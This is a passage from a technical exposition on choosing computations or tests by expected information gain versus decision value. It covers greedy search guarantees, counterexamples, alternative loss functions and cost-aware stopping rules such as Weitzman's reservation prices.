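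The dyadic policy instead fixes every question in advance. For a uniform starting belief and symmetric errors, the player asks whether the target is in the left half, then whether it is in the first or third quarter, then whether it is in the first, third, fifth or seventh eighth, and so on. Each question is about one binary digit of the target's position. Whatever the earlier replies were, the target is in each new set with probability exactly one half, so the policy is optimal even though it ignores those replies. The player can therefore ask all the questions at once, which is useful when a program can run many tests in parallel.

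The two policies have the same expected entropy, but entropy varies more from game to game under bisection. In a simulation by Jedynak and colleagues with a 20% error rate, the entropy under bisection varied widely around its average. Under the dyadic policy with the same error rate, each question lowers the entropy by the same 0.28 bits in every game.

On the four-by-four grid, the dyadic questions are whether the target is in the left half, in the first or third column, in the top half, and in the first or third row. Suppose each reply is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. Only one cell is consistent with all four replies, with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Four cells are each contradicted by exactly one reply and have about 7% each. If the program then runs the conclusive cell test in order of probability, it needs about 2.1 cell tests on average, compared with 8.4 without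 the region tests.

### The conditions for greedy play to be optimal

The theorem has four conditions, and the grid violates the first, that the target is continuous. After the four questions, one cell has 66% of the probability, and no group of whole cells comes closer to an even split than that cell alone. The best fifth question therefore asks about that cell, and it gains 0.49 bits instead of 0.53. From then on, the available gain depends on the earlier questions and answers, so the proof no longer applies. Jedynak and colleagues say that their arguments do not extend easily to discrete targets.

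The player must also be able to choose any set that has the right probability. A program whose region tests cover only certain rectangles often can't do this.

The noise must be the same for every question and independent across questions. Jedynak and colleagues give the example of searching for the point where a decreasing function crosses zero, using noisy measurements of its value. The crossing point is to the left of x if the function is negative at x, and errors are generally more common near the crossing, where the value is close to zero. Tests on stored data can also share errors. Two region tests that cover the same shadow are likely to be wrong together, so the second provides less information than the formula predicts.

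Finally, entropy has to be the right loss, because other losses can favour entirely different questions. If the target is a point in a plane, a player can lower the entropy without limit by finding the point's horizontal position ever more precisely while learning nothing about its height. Jedynak and colleagues address this by dividing the questions between the two coordinates so that uncertainty about each falls at the same rate.

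The result also weakens when there are several targets. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (Han, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) considers a player who asks how many of k objects are in a set and receives the true count. With two objects, each dyadic question yields 1.5 bits, and no question can yield more than log₂ 3 (about 1.58). Reducing the uncertainty by 20 bits per object therefore takes about 27 questions, compared with 40 if the player located the objects one at a time. For any k, the dyadic policy gains at least half as much information as the best possible policy, and greedy play does at least as well as the dyadic policy. Nobody has shown that greedy play is optimal here. *Bayesian Multiple Target Localization* (Rajan, Han and colleagues, 2015) extends the dyadic guarantee to noisy counts, with a factor that depends on the noise and the number of objects.

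### Choosing from a fixed list of tests

A doctor trying to identify a disease has to choose from the available tests, so she can't divide the possible diseases however she likes. Huffman's tree still gives a lower limit on the average number of tests, and *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) uses it for that purpose. But she may need more tests than this limit, because the available ones may not include the questions in the tree.

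Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best decision tree from a given list of tests is NP-hard. The usual substitute is generalized binary search, which runs whichever test splits the remaining probability most evenly. For truthful yes-or-no tests, this is the same as choosing the test with the highest expected information gain. When tests have three or more possible results, the two rules can lead to different choices.

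Li and colleagues summarize the known results on greedy search's worst case. With n hypotheses, greedy search needs at most on the order of log n times as many tests as the best tree. When the hypotheses have unequal probabilities, guaranteeing anything substantially better is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor.

Li and colleagues prove a better guarantee for n equally likely hypotheses. If the best tree averages T tests, greedy search needs at most about 6 log n / log T times as many, and they construct problems in which it needs a multiple of that order. The guarantee is strongest when the available tests are so poor that even the best tree needs many of them. For a million hypotheses and a best tree that averages 20 tests, the limit is almost 28 times as many, which is too loose to predict ordinary performance.

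Finding a tree within a factor of less than 4 of the best is NP-hard for equally likely hypotheses, but no one knows whether a fast method can always get within some constant factor. Li and colleagues found a slower algorithm that does, and its running time grows less than exponentially with n.

### Why greedy search does as well as it does

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) traces the guarantees to a form of diminishing returns. A score is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a test never increases as the results of other tests come in.

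The expected number of cells that a test eliminates has this property, but information gain in bits does not. Once only eight cells of the grid are left, the number of cells a cell test is expected to eliminate falls from 1.875 to 1.75, while its information gain rises from 0.34 to 0.54 bits. For truthful yes-or-no tests, both scores rank the available tests in the same order, so a proof about eliminated possibilities also applies to a player who maximizes information gain.

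Suppose the best plan would take at most ten more tests. Together, those tests must eliminate everything that remains, and none of them would eliminate more later than it would now. So at least one of them would eliminate at least a tenth of the remainder if run now, and the greedy rule chooses a test at least that good. The remainder shrinks by about a tenth with each test, so the number of tests the greedy rule needs grows with the logarithm of the amount to be eliminated.

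Diminishing returns also help a reasoner with a fixed budget. Golovin and Krause prove that a greedy player with k tests achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score of the best plan with k tests. The same property speeds up the choice of tests, because a test's old score is an upper limit on its present one. The program can therefore skip any test whose old score is below the best new score. On two sensor-selection problems, this made the greedy algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster without changing its choices.

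Golovin and Krause first announced that greedy search needs, on average, at most 1 + ln Q times as many tests as the best plan, where Q is the score needed to finish, counted in whole units such as hypotheses eliminated. Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out an error in the proof in 2017, and the corrected version gave the weaker limit of (1 + ln Q)². Al-Thani and colleagues then proved a limit of 4(1 + ln Q).

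Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, showed that the original claim is false. Their simplest counterexample has four hidden switches, each of which is on with the same probability, and a player who wants a single positive result:

- Test a is positive if switch 1 or 2 is on.
- Test b is positive if switch 3 or 4 is on.
- Test c is positive if switch 1 or 3 is on.
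- Test d is always positive but costs more.

The best plan runs a, then b, then d, stopping at the first positive result. The tests a, b and c look equally good at first, so a greedy player may start with c. If c is negative, a and b each have only one unchecked switch left, and the player runs both before turning to d. If each switch has a probability of about 0.28 of being on, the greedy order uses 15% more of the budget on average.

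A computer search found a larger example in which greedy search uses 30% more resources. In both examples Q is 1, so 1 + ln Q and its square both equal 1, and the examples disprove both the original limit and the corrected one. Together with the proof by Al-Thani and colleagues, the examples show that the best general multiplier of 1 + ln Q is between 1.3 and 4.

### When greedy information gain does badly

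All of these guarantees assume truthful results. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, handle noise by splitting each hypothesis into several, one for each pattern of errors that the tests might produce. In diagnosis, for instance, the disease and the pattern of errors together determine every test result. The player only wants to know the disease, so the task becomes finding which group of hypotheses contains the true one.

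Generalized binary search can waste tests telling apart possibilities in the same group. Suppose the program only needs to know whether the target is in cell 16, and has a truthful test for each cell. Testing cell 16 would be enough. But when all the cells are equally likely, every test splits the probability in the same way, so the search may start with cell 1 and continue in order. With n cells, it then needs about n/2 tests on average.

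An obvious repair is to measure information gain about the groups alone. This would choose the test of cell 16 immediately, but Golovin and colleagues construct another problem in which it fails. In terms of a photograph, suppose there are 1,024 cells and a 50% chance that the image is a negative, with light and dark reversed. The program has three kinds of useful test:

- A polarity test shows whether the image is a negative.
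- Ten region tests each cover half the cells, like the dyadic questions, but their answers are reversed if the image is a negative.
- A cell test for each cell shows whether the target is there.

The polarity test and the ten region tests together always identify the target's cell, so eleven tests are enough. But the polarity test alone has an expected information gain of zero about the target's location. So does a region test alone, because a yes is equally likely to mean yes or no until the polarity is known. A cell test has a small positive gain, so a greedy program tests the cells one at a time and needs about 512 tests on average.

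Replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty does not help. Golovin and colleagues prove that the same failure affects every greedy rule that scores a test only by how it would change the probabilities of the groups. That includes the myopic value of information when the decision is to name the group. These rules fail because the tests are complementary, meaning that a set of them can be worth far more than the sum of their separate values. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also states that greedy rules can do arbitrarily badly with such tests. Golovin and Krause show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can come close to the best plan for some problems that lack diminishing returns.

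For problems like the photographic negative, Golovin and colleagues propose a score called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². A line joins each pair of hypotheses from different groups, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. A result cuts a line when it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The program runs the test that cuts the most weight in expectation, and stops when no lines are left.

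In the photographic example, each hypothesis is a cell and a polarity, and the two hypotheses for each cell form a group. The polarity test rules out one hypothesis in every group, which cuts three quarters of the weight, and a region test cuts the same amount. A cell test is expected to cut only about 0.3%, so the program avoids it. EC² also chooses correctly when the question is whether the target is in cell 16, because testing that cell cuts every line whatever the result.

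The EC² score has diminishing returns, so it comes with a logarithmic guarantee. The original proof relied on the theorem later found to be flawed, but the result of Al-Thani and colleagues gives a similar guarantee with a larger constant. With EC², the program must still list the possible patterns of errors, and there can be exponentially many.

Golovin and colleagues also tested a faster approximation of EC² by using it to find out which of four economic theories describes a person's choices between lotteries. They simulated 1,000 noisy responders and compared how often each rule identified the right theory. The approximation did best, followed by information gain and then by choosing tests at random. Generalized binary search and the myopic value of information did significantly worse than random choice. In a second simulation of 500 responders, where the theories' parameters were also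 uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. Information gain beat random choice in both simulations, so the extreme failures that are possible in theory may be uncommon in practice, but one set of lottery questions is weak evidence for that.

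## When the most informative computation is not the most useful

A computation's expected information gain equals its value when the program reports a probability for every possibility and its loss depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. With other losses, information gain and value can differ, and sometimes they rank computations in opposite orders.

### When the two measures are equal

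Suppose the program searching the photograph doesn't have to pick a cell. It reports a forecast q, which assigns a probability to each of the 16 cells, and its loss is −log₂ q(true cell). A forecast that gives the true cell a probability of 1 loses nothing, one that gives it 1/2 loses 1, and one that gives it 1/16 loses 4. Tuisov proves that under this loss the gross myopic value of a computation is exactly its expected information gain:

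1. If the program's beliefs are p, a forecast q has an expected loss of −Σ p(z) log₂ q(z), where z runs over the cells.
2. That loss exceeds the entropy of p by Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z) / q(z)]. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best forecast is therefore p itself, and its expected loss is the entropy H(p).
3. After a result r, the program's beliefs are p_r. The best forecast is now p_r, with an expected loss of H(p_r).
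4. The gross myopic value is the expected loss before the computation minus the average expected loss after it, or H(p) − Σ P(r) H(p_r). That is the definition of expected information gain.

For example, an error-free test of half the cells lowers the expected loss from 4 to 3, so it is worth 1. By the same arithmetic, if a sponsor pays a forecaster b times the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the true outcome, each bit the forecaster learns raises the expected payment by b, as described in the forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*.

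Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gave a reason for choosing the logarithm. Suppose a scientist must report a probability distribution, and the score meets three conditions: only an honest report maximizes the expected score, the report affects the score only through the probability it gives to the truth, and the score varies smoothly with that probability. Bernardo showed that the score must then be a multiple of the logarithm of that probability, plus a term that does not depend on the report. The extra term cancels on average, so the best experiment is the one with the highest expected information gain. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. The result requires more than two possible answers, as Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*.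 With only two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the second condition rules out very little.

The argument depends mostly on that second condition, which is open to doubt. A later essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, concedes that the condition is harder to justify than honesty. Suppose two forecasts each give half their probability to the true cell. The first gives the rest to the cell next to it, and the second gives the rest to a far corner. Both forecasts have a logarithmic loss of 1, but a robot arm with a wide gripper would do much better with the first.

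### When only the best guess counts

Now suppose the program must name one cell, and its loss is 1 if the cell is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected loss is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest cell, so the gross myopic value of a computation is the expected rise in the top probability:

E[max over z of p(z | r)] − max over z of p(z)

After an error-free yes-or-no test, the program's chance of guessing right is the probability of the most likely cell on the "yes" side plus that of the most likely cell on the "no" side. Any test that separates the two most likely cells is therefore optimal, regardless of how it divides the others.

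Suppose the target is in cell A with probability 0.3, in cell B with probability 0.2, and in each of ten other cells with probability 0.05. Testing whether the target is in A or B splits the probability evenly and gains one bit, but it raises the chance of a right guess only from 0.30 to 0.35. Testing B alone gains 0.72 bits and raises the chance to 0.50. A program that maximized information gain would choose the first test and get a quarter of the improvement that the second would give.

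### When the size of the shortfall counts

A wrong choice often does little harm because the chosen act is nearly as good as the best one. If loss is how far the chosen act falls short of the best, the gross myopic value of a computation is the expected rise in the estimated value of the act that looks best. Statisticians call this the knowledge gradient. In the choice between a safe and a risky act, the values of 4 and 2 for the slow and fast computations were knowledge gradients.

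When two acts are nearly tied, a computation can be informative but of little use. Suppose one act is worth 10 for certain and a second is equally likely to be worth 9.9 or 10.1. Computing the second act's value provides one bit of information about which act is best, but raises the expected value of the program's choice by only 0.05.

The difference between informative and useful computations matters in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate, such as how a material's strength depends on its recipe. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of choosing the next input to try. Entropy search reduces uncertainty about which input is best, as if the final output were a forecast scored by the logarithmic loss. The knowledge gradient assumes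 that the user will finally choose a single input, which may be untried. Expected improvement makes the same assumption but restricts the choice to inputs already tried. With the last two, the loss depends on how well the chosen input performs, not on how close it is to the best one.

All of these measures follow one pattern, which *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces to the statistician Morris DeGroot. Uncertainty is the expected loss from the best decision the program could make given its beliefs, and the value of a computation is how much it is expected to reduce that loss.

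| What the program must finally do | Loss | Expected loss if it stops now |
|---|---|---|
| Give a probability for every possibility | −log₂ of the probability given to the truth | Entropy |
| Name one possibility | 1 if wrong | 1 minus the top probability |
| Estimate a number | Squared error | Variance |
| Choose an act | Shortfall from the best act | Value of perfect information |

### A counterexample with two bits

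Tuisov proves that the amount of information a computation gives about the best final decision can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the computation's value. In his example, the program must report two unknown bits.

Suppose the robot has found the glove. The glove is equally likely to be left-handed or right-handed, and there is a 10% chance that it has broken glass inside. An error about the hand has weight 0.01, and an error about the glass has weight 1. The loss is the total weight of the errors divided by 1.01, so it never exceeds 1. One computation would determine which hand the glove fits and another would determine whether there is glass inside, but the program has time for only one.

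If the program computes nothing, it guesses the hand, which is wrong half the time, and reports that there is no glass, which is wrong 10% of the time. Its expected loss is then (0.005 + 0.1) / 1.01 ≈ 0.104.

| Computation | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected loss afterwards | Gross myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Determine the hand | 1.00 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| Determine whether there is glass | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.099 |

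A program that maximized information gain would determine the hand, although doing so is worth only 5% as much as checking for glass. If either computation took time equivalent to a loss of 0.01, determining the hand would not be worth doing.

In general, if the error about the hand has weight ε and the chance of glass is q, the ratio of the two values is ε / 2q. With a weight of 0.0001, the ratio falls to 0.05%, and smaller weights can make it arbitrarily small. Information gain makes the right choice only if an error about the hand matters at least a fifth as much as an error about the glass. The example doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice, but it only requires an unlikely possibility to matter far more than a likely one, which isn't unusual.

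### What little information can be worth

There is a limit in the other direction. Tuisov proves that if the loss lies between 0 and L_max and depends only on the target, then

gross myopic value ≤ L_max × √(I / 2)

where I is the expected information gain about that target in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

The proof uses two measures of how much a result changes the program's beliefs. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum from the proof about forecasts, here computed between the new beliefs and the old.

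1. If no event's probability changes by more than some amount t, the expected loss of any given decision changes by at most L_max × t. The expected loss of the best decision therefore changes by at most L_max × t too.
2. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. It links the two measures, because a result that carries little information cannot move any probability far.
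3. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. The average divergence over all results is the expected information gain, so the bound follows.

A program must guess how a hidden coin has landed, and it loses 1 if it guesses wrong. A computation gives the right answer 60% of the time. Either result moves the probability of one side from 0.5 to 0.6, a total variation of 0.1. The divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201 nats, so the bound is √0.01007 ≈ 0.1003. The computation's actual value is 0.1, because it raises the chance of a right guess from 0.5 to 0.6.

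The bound can be almost exact, and a computation that yields only 0.03 bits can be worth as much as the check for glass. Determining which hand the glove fits yields more than thirty times as much information as the coin computation, but it is worth only 0.005, well below its upper bound of 0.59.

The bound is useful mainly for ruling computations out. If a computation would gain only 0.001 bits and the loss cannot exceed 1, its gross myopic value is at most 0.019. If the time it takes is worth 0.02, it isn't worth running for its own result. It may still be worth running if it makes later computations more useful, as the polarity test did for the photographic negative.

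The program also has to measure information about the right target, which may need to include more than which act is best. Suppose a safe act is worth 0, and a risky act is equally likely to turn out better or worse than that. In one situation, the risky act either gains 10 or loses 1. In another, it either gains 1 or loses 10. A computation would show which situation holds. It yields no information about which act is better, since the odds are even in both situations. But the program will take the risky act in the first situation, where it is worth 4.5 on average, and the safe act in the second. If the two situations are equally likely, the computation is worth 2.25. To apply the bound, the program would have to include the possible gains and losses in the target.

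### Comparisons that do not depend on the loss

For some pairs of computations, the choice of loss cannot reverse the ranking. If the program could produce computation B's result by discarding detail from computation A's result, or by adding noise to it, then A is at least as good as B for every decision and every starting belief. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot attributes this idea to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. He illustrates it with a measurement that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 1 and 4 under the other. A cruder instrument shows only whether the measurement is above 2.

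If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the full measurement gains 0.33 bits on average and the crude one gains 0.08, but both raise the chance of naming the right hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3. The full measurement is conclusive a third of the time and useless otherwise, while the crude one always gives a weak hint. The extra quarter of a bit doesn't help someone who only has to name a hypothesis, though it might help with another decision.

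### The case for seeking information for its own sake

A reasoner often doesn't know what its final decision will be. Bernardo's argument started from this problem, since scientists usually don't clearly know the utility of their results. In *The Rational Analysis of Inquiry*, Chater, Crocker and Pickering (1998) distinguish "disinterested" inquiry, which aims to learn as much as possible, from inquiry that aims at better decisions. They point out that pure research can have enormous practical benefits, but nobody can tell beforehand which projects will have them. Funding research for the knowledge it will produce is therefore a reasonable substitute for funding only the useful projects.

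Chater and colleagues apply the same reasoning to perception. A frog's visual system detects small, dark, moving shapes, and the frog snaps at them because they are usually flies. This link between information and action is simple and fixed, so a theory of what the frog should look for can start from the value of eating flies. Human vision groups lines and edges into objects, and the same grouping rule may help a person recognize a friend or a lion. The lion itself may require no action if it is behind bars. Because the uses vary so much, Chater and colleagues suggest treating this kind of perception as disinterested.

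Chater and colleagues use the label "disinterested" loosely in their own treatment of language. They apply it to the resolution of ambiguous sentences, but say the reader's language system aims to maximize the probability of finding the correct interpretation. They present this aim as a tractable approximation. It corresponds to the best-guess loss, which can favour different computations than entropy does.

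Disinterested inquiry also makes it hard to account for the resources a computation uses. Information gain is measured in bits and the use of resources in utility, so a reasoner cannot subtract one from the other. Chater and colleagues propose fixing a budget and seeking the most information within it, but this does not determine how large the budget should be.

### Do unknown future uses favour entropy?

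A reasoner that doesn't know which decision it will face can average the loss over all the decisions it might face. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to show that this average is a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The scoring rule depends on which decisions the reasoner expects.

Consider an event with probability q and a decision about whether to prepare for it. Each decision has a cutoff r, and the reasoner prepares if q is above r. In Levinstein's example, the inconvenience of an umbrella and the unpleasantness of getting wet give a cutoff of 2/5. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, scale the losses so that failing to prepare when the event happens loses 1 − r, and preparing needlessly loses r. The expected loss is then q(1 − r) if q is at or below the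 cutoff and (1 − q)r if it is above. If decisions with cutoff r have a weight of 1 / [r(1 − r)], the total expected loss is

∫ from q to 1 of (q / r) dr + ∫ from 0 to q of [(1 − q) / (1 − r)] dr = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is the entropy in nats. If every cutoff has the same weight, the total is q(1 − q)/2 instead, which corresponds to scoring forecasts by their squared error.

Entropy suits a reasoner who expects the most important decisions to have probability cutoffs close to 0 or 1, where it matters whether something is nearly certain or completely certain. Fully resolving a 50% question reduces entropy about 12 times as much as fully resolving a 1% question. For the squared-error measure, the ratio is about 25. Levinstein uses the example of the risk that one's house will burn down. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal when buying insurance, and the logarithmic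 score reflects this. But the score also gives weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which has no practical importance to a homeowner. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below roughly one half, so differences near 0 or 1 don't deserve much weight.

Unknown uses are thus a good reason to value information broadly, but they don't by themselves justify choosing entropy. The weights above add up to infinity near 0 and 1, so they can come from a probability distribution over decisions only if the stakes grow without limit at the extremes.

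Knowledge might be good whatever its uses, and some philosophers hold that accuracy is the only thing that matters about beliefs as such. They still have to say how to measure accuracy, and Levinstein shows that intuition is an unreliable guide. Suppose someone will draw one ball at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. If inaccuracy is the sum of the differences between each probability and the truth, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 scores 4/3, while a person who absurdly gives every colour a probability of 0 gets a better score of 1.

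Even someone who only wants knowledge has to choose what to learn about. Levinstein mentions the question of whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. The answer would provide a full bit of information, more than most weather forecasts, but almost nobody will ever act on it. Any reason to prefer the forecast has to be something other than the amount of information, and the obvious one is that people make decisions that depend on rain.

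### Can a richer measure remove the conflict?

DeGroot argues that information and utility are less distinct than they seem, because anyone who chooses a measure of information has in effect chosen a decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica prove more generally that a measure of uncertainty is the expected loss from ignorance in some decision problem if and only if it is zero under certainty and never rises, on average, when the reasoner learns something. Entropy and the other measures in the table of losses meet these conditions. A reasoner can therefore always maximize "information", provided it chooses the measure that matches its decision.

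Neiswanger and colleagues turn this into a method. The user specifies the possible final decisions and the loss, and the program chooses the inputs expected to reduce the corresponding uncertainty most. If a laboratory plans to make several final materials and keep only the best, the program should look for candidates that are each promising but unlikely to fail together. Neither entropy search nor the ordinary knowledge gradient is designed to find such a set.

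Changing the target while keeping Shannon's entropy is a weaker remedy. In the example of the glove, the program could measure information about the glass alone and would then choose correctly. But it would assign zero value to determining the hand, and so would never do it, even if it took no time. Changing the scoring rule works better. If the program forecasts both bits and the logarithmic loss for the hand has a weight of 0.01, determining the hand is worth 0.01 and checking for glass is worth 0.47. The ranking is now correct, although the ratio of the two values is 2% instead of the true 5%. However, setting that weight requires knowing how much each error matters, which Bernardo's scientist does not know.

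## Costs, budgets and when to stop

How a reasoner should weigh a computation's value against the resources it uses depends on how computing is limited. Tuisov distinguishes three problems: reasoning with a penalty for each unit of computation, reasoning within a fixed budget, and reaching a guaranteed answer with as little computation as possible.

| Problem | What the reasoner minimizes | When it stops |
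|---|---|---|
| Price | Expected loss plus λ times the total cost | When no computation has a positive net value |
| Fixed budget | Expected loss, with a total cost of at most B | When nothing it can still afford would lower the expected loss |
| Guaranteed answer | Expected total cost, with no chance of a loss | As soon as one decision is right in every case still possible |

A company that rents computers by the hour pays for each extra hour of computation. A chess program with ten seconds for each move has a fixed budget, and if it cannot save unused seconds for later moves, it gains nothing by finishing early. Tuisov's example of a guaranteed answer is A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* keeps a lower limit on the length of every route it has not finished exploring. It can stop once its best complete route is no longer than any of those limits, without calculating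 the exact lengths of the other routes.

With small changes, the Bellman equation covers all three problems. If the budget is fixed, the reasoner must also keep track of how much is left. If the answer must be guaranteed, the reasoner adds up costs until it reaches a state where it may stop.

### One set of tests, several best plans

Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of 8 cells, and test results are always correct. Testing a group of cells costs 1, and testing a single cell costs 0.5. Testing half the cells gains 1 bit per unit cost. Testing a single cell gains only 0.54 bits but costs half as much, so it gains about 1.09 bits per unit cost. A program that maximizes gain per unit cost will therefore start by testing a single cell.

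If the program must find the target for certain, it does better to halve the cells first than to test a single cell. If it starts with a single cell, its best option is to keep testing one cell at a time, which takes 4.375 tests and uses 2.19 units of the budget on average. Halving first uses 1 unit and leaves four cells, which take an average of 2.25 single-cell tests to search, for an average total of 2.13 units. It also lowers the maximum from 3.5 units to 2.5.

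Both plans must gain 3 bits in total, so the better one is the one with the higher average gain per unit cost over the whole plan. The gain per unit cost from single-cell tests rises as the number of cells falls, from 1.09 bits with eight cells left to 1.62 with four and 2 with two. Halving gains slightly less per unit cost at first, but it gets the program sooner to the stage where few cells are left and single-cell tests work best.

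Subtracting cost from expected information gain gives another ranking. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) multiplies cost by a factor λ to convert it to bits. A question is then worth asking only if its expected information gain exceeds λ times its cost, and the best question has the largest difference. If λ is 0.5, halving nets 0.50 bits and a single-cell test nets 0.29. If λ is 0.95, halving nets 0.05 and a single-cell test nets 0.07, so the order reverses.

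Dividing a test's gain by its cost and subtracting λ times the cost from the gain always give the same answer about whether the test is worth running, because the gain exceeds λ times the cost exactly when the gain per unit cost exceeds λ. But the two methods can rank different worthwhile tests as best. Dutta and colleagues treat the two rankings as equivalent when a reasoner spends a fixed budget greedily in small units, but these tests do not come in small units.

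Now suppose the program has a fixed budget and must name one cell at the end. Each truthful test splits the possibilities into smaller groups, and the chance of naming the right cell is the number of groups the plan separates, divided by 8. With a budget of 1, the program can test two single cells, which separates three groups, or halve the cells once, which separates two. With a budget of 2, it can halve the cells and then test two single cells in the remaining half, which separates six groups, while four single-cell tests separate only five.

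If each test has a cost instead, the best plan depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The table gives the loss from a wrong answer in the same units as that cost.

| Problem | Best first test | Result of the best plan | Result of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target for certain | Half the cells | Average cost 2.13 | 2.19 if it starts with one cell |
| Budget of 1 | One cell | 37.5% chance of success | 25% if it halves first |
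| Budget of 2 | Half the cells | 75% chance of success | 62.5% if it starts with one cell |
| Price, with a loss of 2 for a wrong answer | None | Expected total 1.75 | 2.13 if it finds the target |
| Price, with a loss of 3 for a wrong answer | Half the cells | Expected total 2.13 | 2.63 if it guesses at once |

In the last row, no single test is worth its cost, so a program that looked only one test ahead would guess immediately.

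### When to divide by cost

Dividing by cost is exactly right in one classic problem, where an object is in one of several boxes and looking in the right box may fail to reveal it. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers a searcher who earns the same reward wherever the object is found. The best strategy is always either to stop or to search the box with the highest chance of success per unit cost. The chance of success here is a probability rather than a number of bits, and it equals the probability that the object is in the box times the probability of finding it if it is there.

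Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a more general price problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, a known distribution of possible rewards and a fee for opening it. The searcher may open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward. For a computing program, opening a box corresponds to working out how good one of the available acts is. Each box has a reservation price z, defined by

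c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee and x the reward. If the searcher already held a sure reward of z, she would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Weitzman also includes delays and interest, but the example works without them. The company should develop omega first, even though alpha has the higher net value on its own (62.5 against 28) and the higher expected saving per unit cost (about 5.2 against 2.4). Omega has the higher reservation price, which is 140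 because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20, while alpha's is 70.

Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha, because the company can skip alpha and save its cost if omega succeeds, whereas omega is still worth trying even if alpha does well. Neither subtracting nor dividing accounts for this, since each project's value is calculated on its own.

The formula also explains the case of the lost object. If every box holds either the same reward R, with probability p, or nothing, then z = R − c/p, so the searcher should open the box with the highest p/c first. The solution requires that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and Weitzman warns that it does not readily generalize.

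Dividing by cost has a weaker justification for twenty questions with unequal costs. In *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs*, Guillory and Bilmes (2009) study a greedy rule that chooses the question with the most "shrinkage" per unit cost, where shrinkage is the average amount of probability that an answer rules out. They prove that the rule's average cost is at most 12 ln(1/p) times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. The multiplier does not depend on the questions' costs.

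With the eight cells, halving has a shrinkage of 0.50 per unit cost and a single-cell test has 0.44, so this rule halves first. With four cells left, halving still has 0.50 but a single-cell test has 0.75, so the rule switches to single cells. This is the best plan, which the rule based on information gain per unit cost missed. The guarantee is too loose to explain this result, since it allows a cost about 25 times the minimum.

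Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, chooses tests in sets rather than scoring them one at a time. The algorithm finds a low-cost set of tests that would together split the remaining hypotheses into sufficiently small groups, runs tests from that set until few enough hypotheses are left, then looks for a new set. With n hypotheses, the worst-case cost is less than 3.65 log₂ n times the minimum, and the average cost is less than 7.3 log₂ n times the minimum.

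Dividing a computation's value by its cost is least reliable when the budget is fixed. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) relates the practice to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The value of a set in that problem is the sum of its items' values, so choosing items by value per unit cost achieves at least half of the best total, as long as one also checks whether the single most valuable item would be better alone. The value of a set of computations is often not the sum of their separate values, because the reasoner will take only one act in the end.

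Suppose a program has a budget of 10. One computation costs 10 and has an even chance of finding an act worth 100, so its expected value is 5 per unit cost. Ten others cost 1 each, and each has an even chance of finding an act worth 12, so each has an expected value of 6 per unit cost. A program that picks the highest value per unit cost starts with one of the ten and then has too little budget left for the large computation. It ends with an act worth at most 12, when it could have averaged 50. If the small computations cost even less and find acts worth even less, the result can be worse by any factor. Astudillo and colleagues prove this for the standard rule, which divides expected improvement by cost, and for the rule that ignores cost. The rule that ignores cost can spend the whole budget on one computation that is barely better than each of many low-cost ones.

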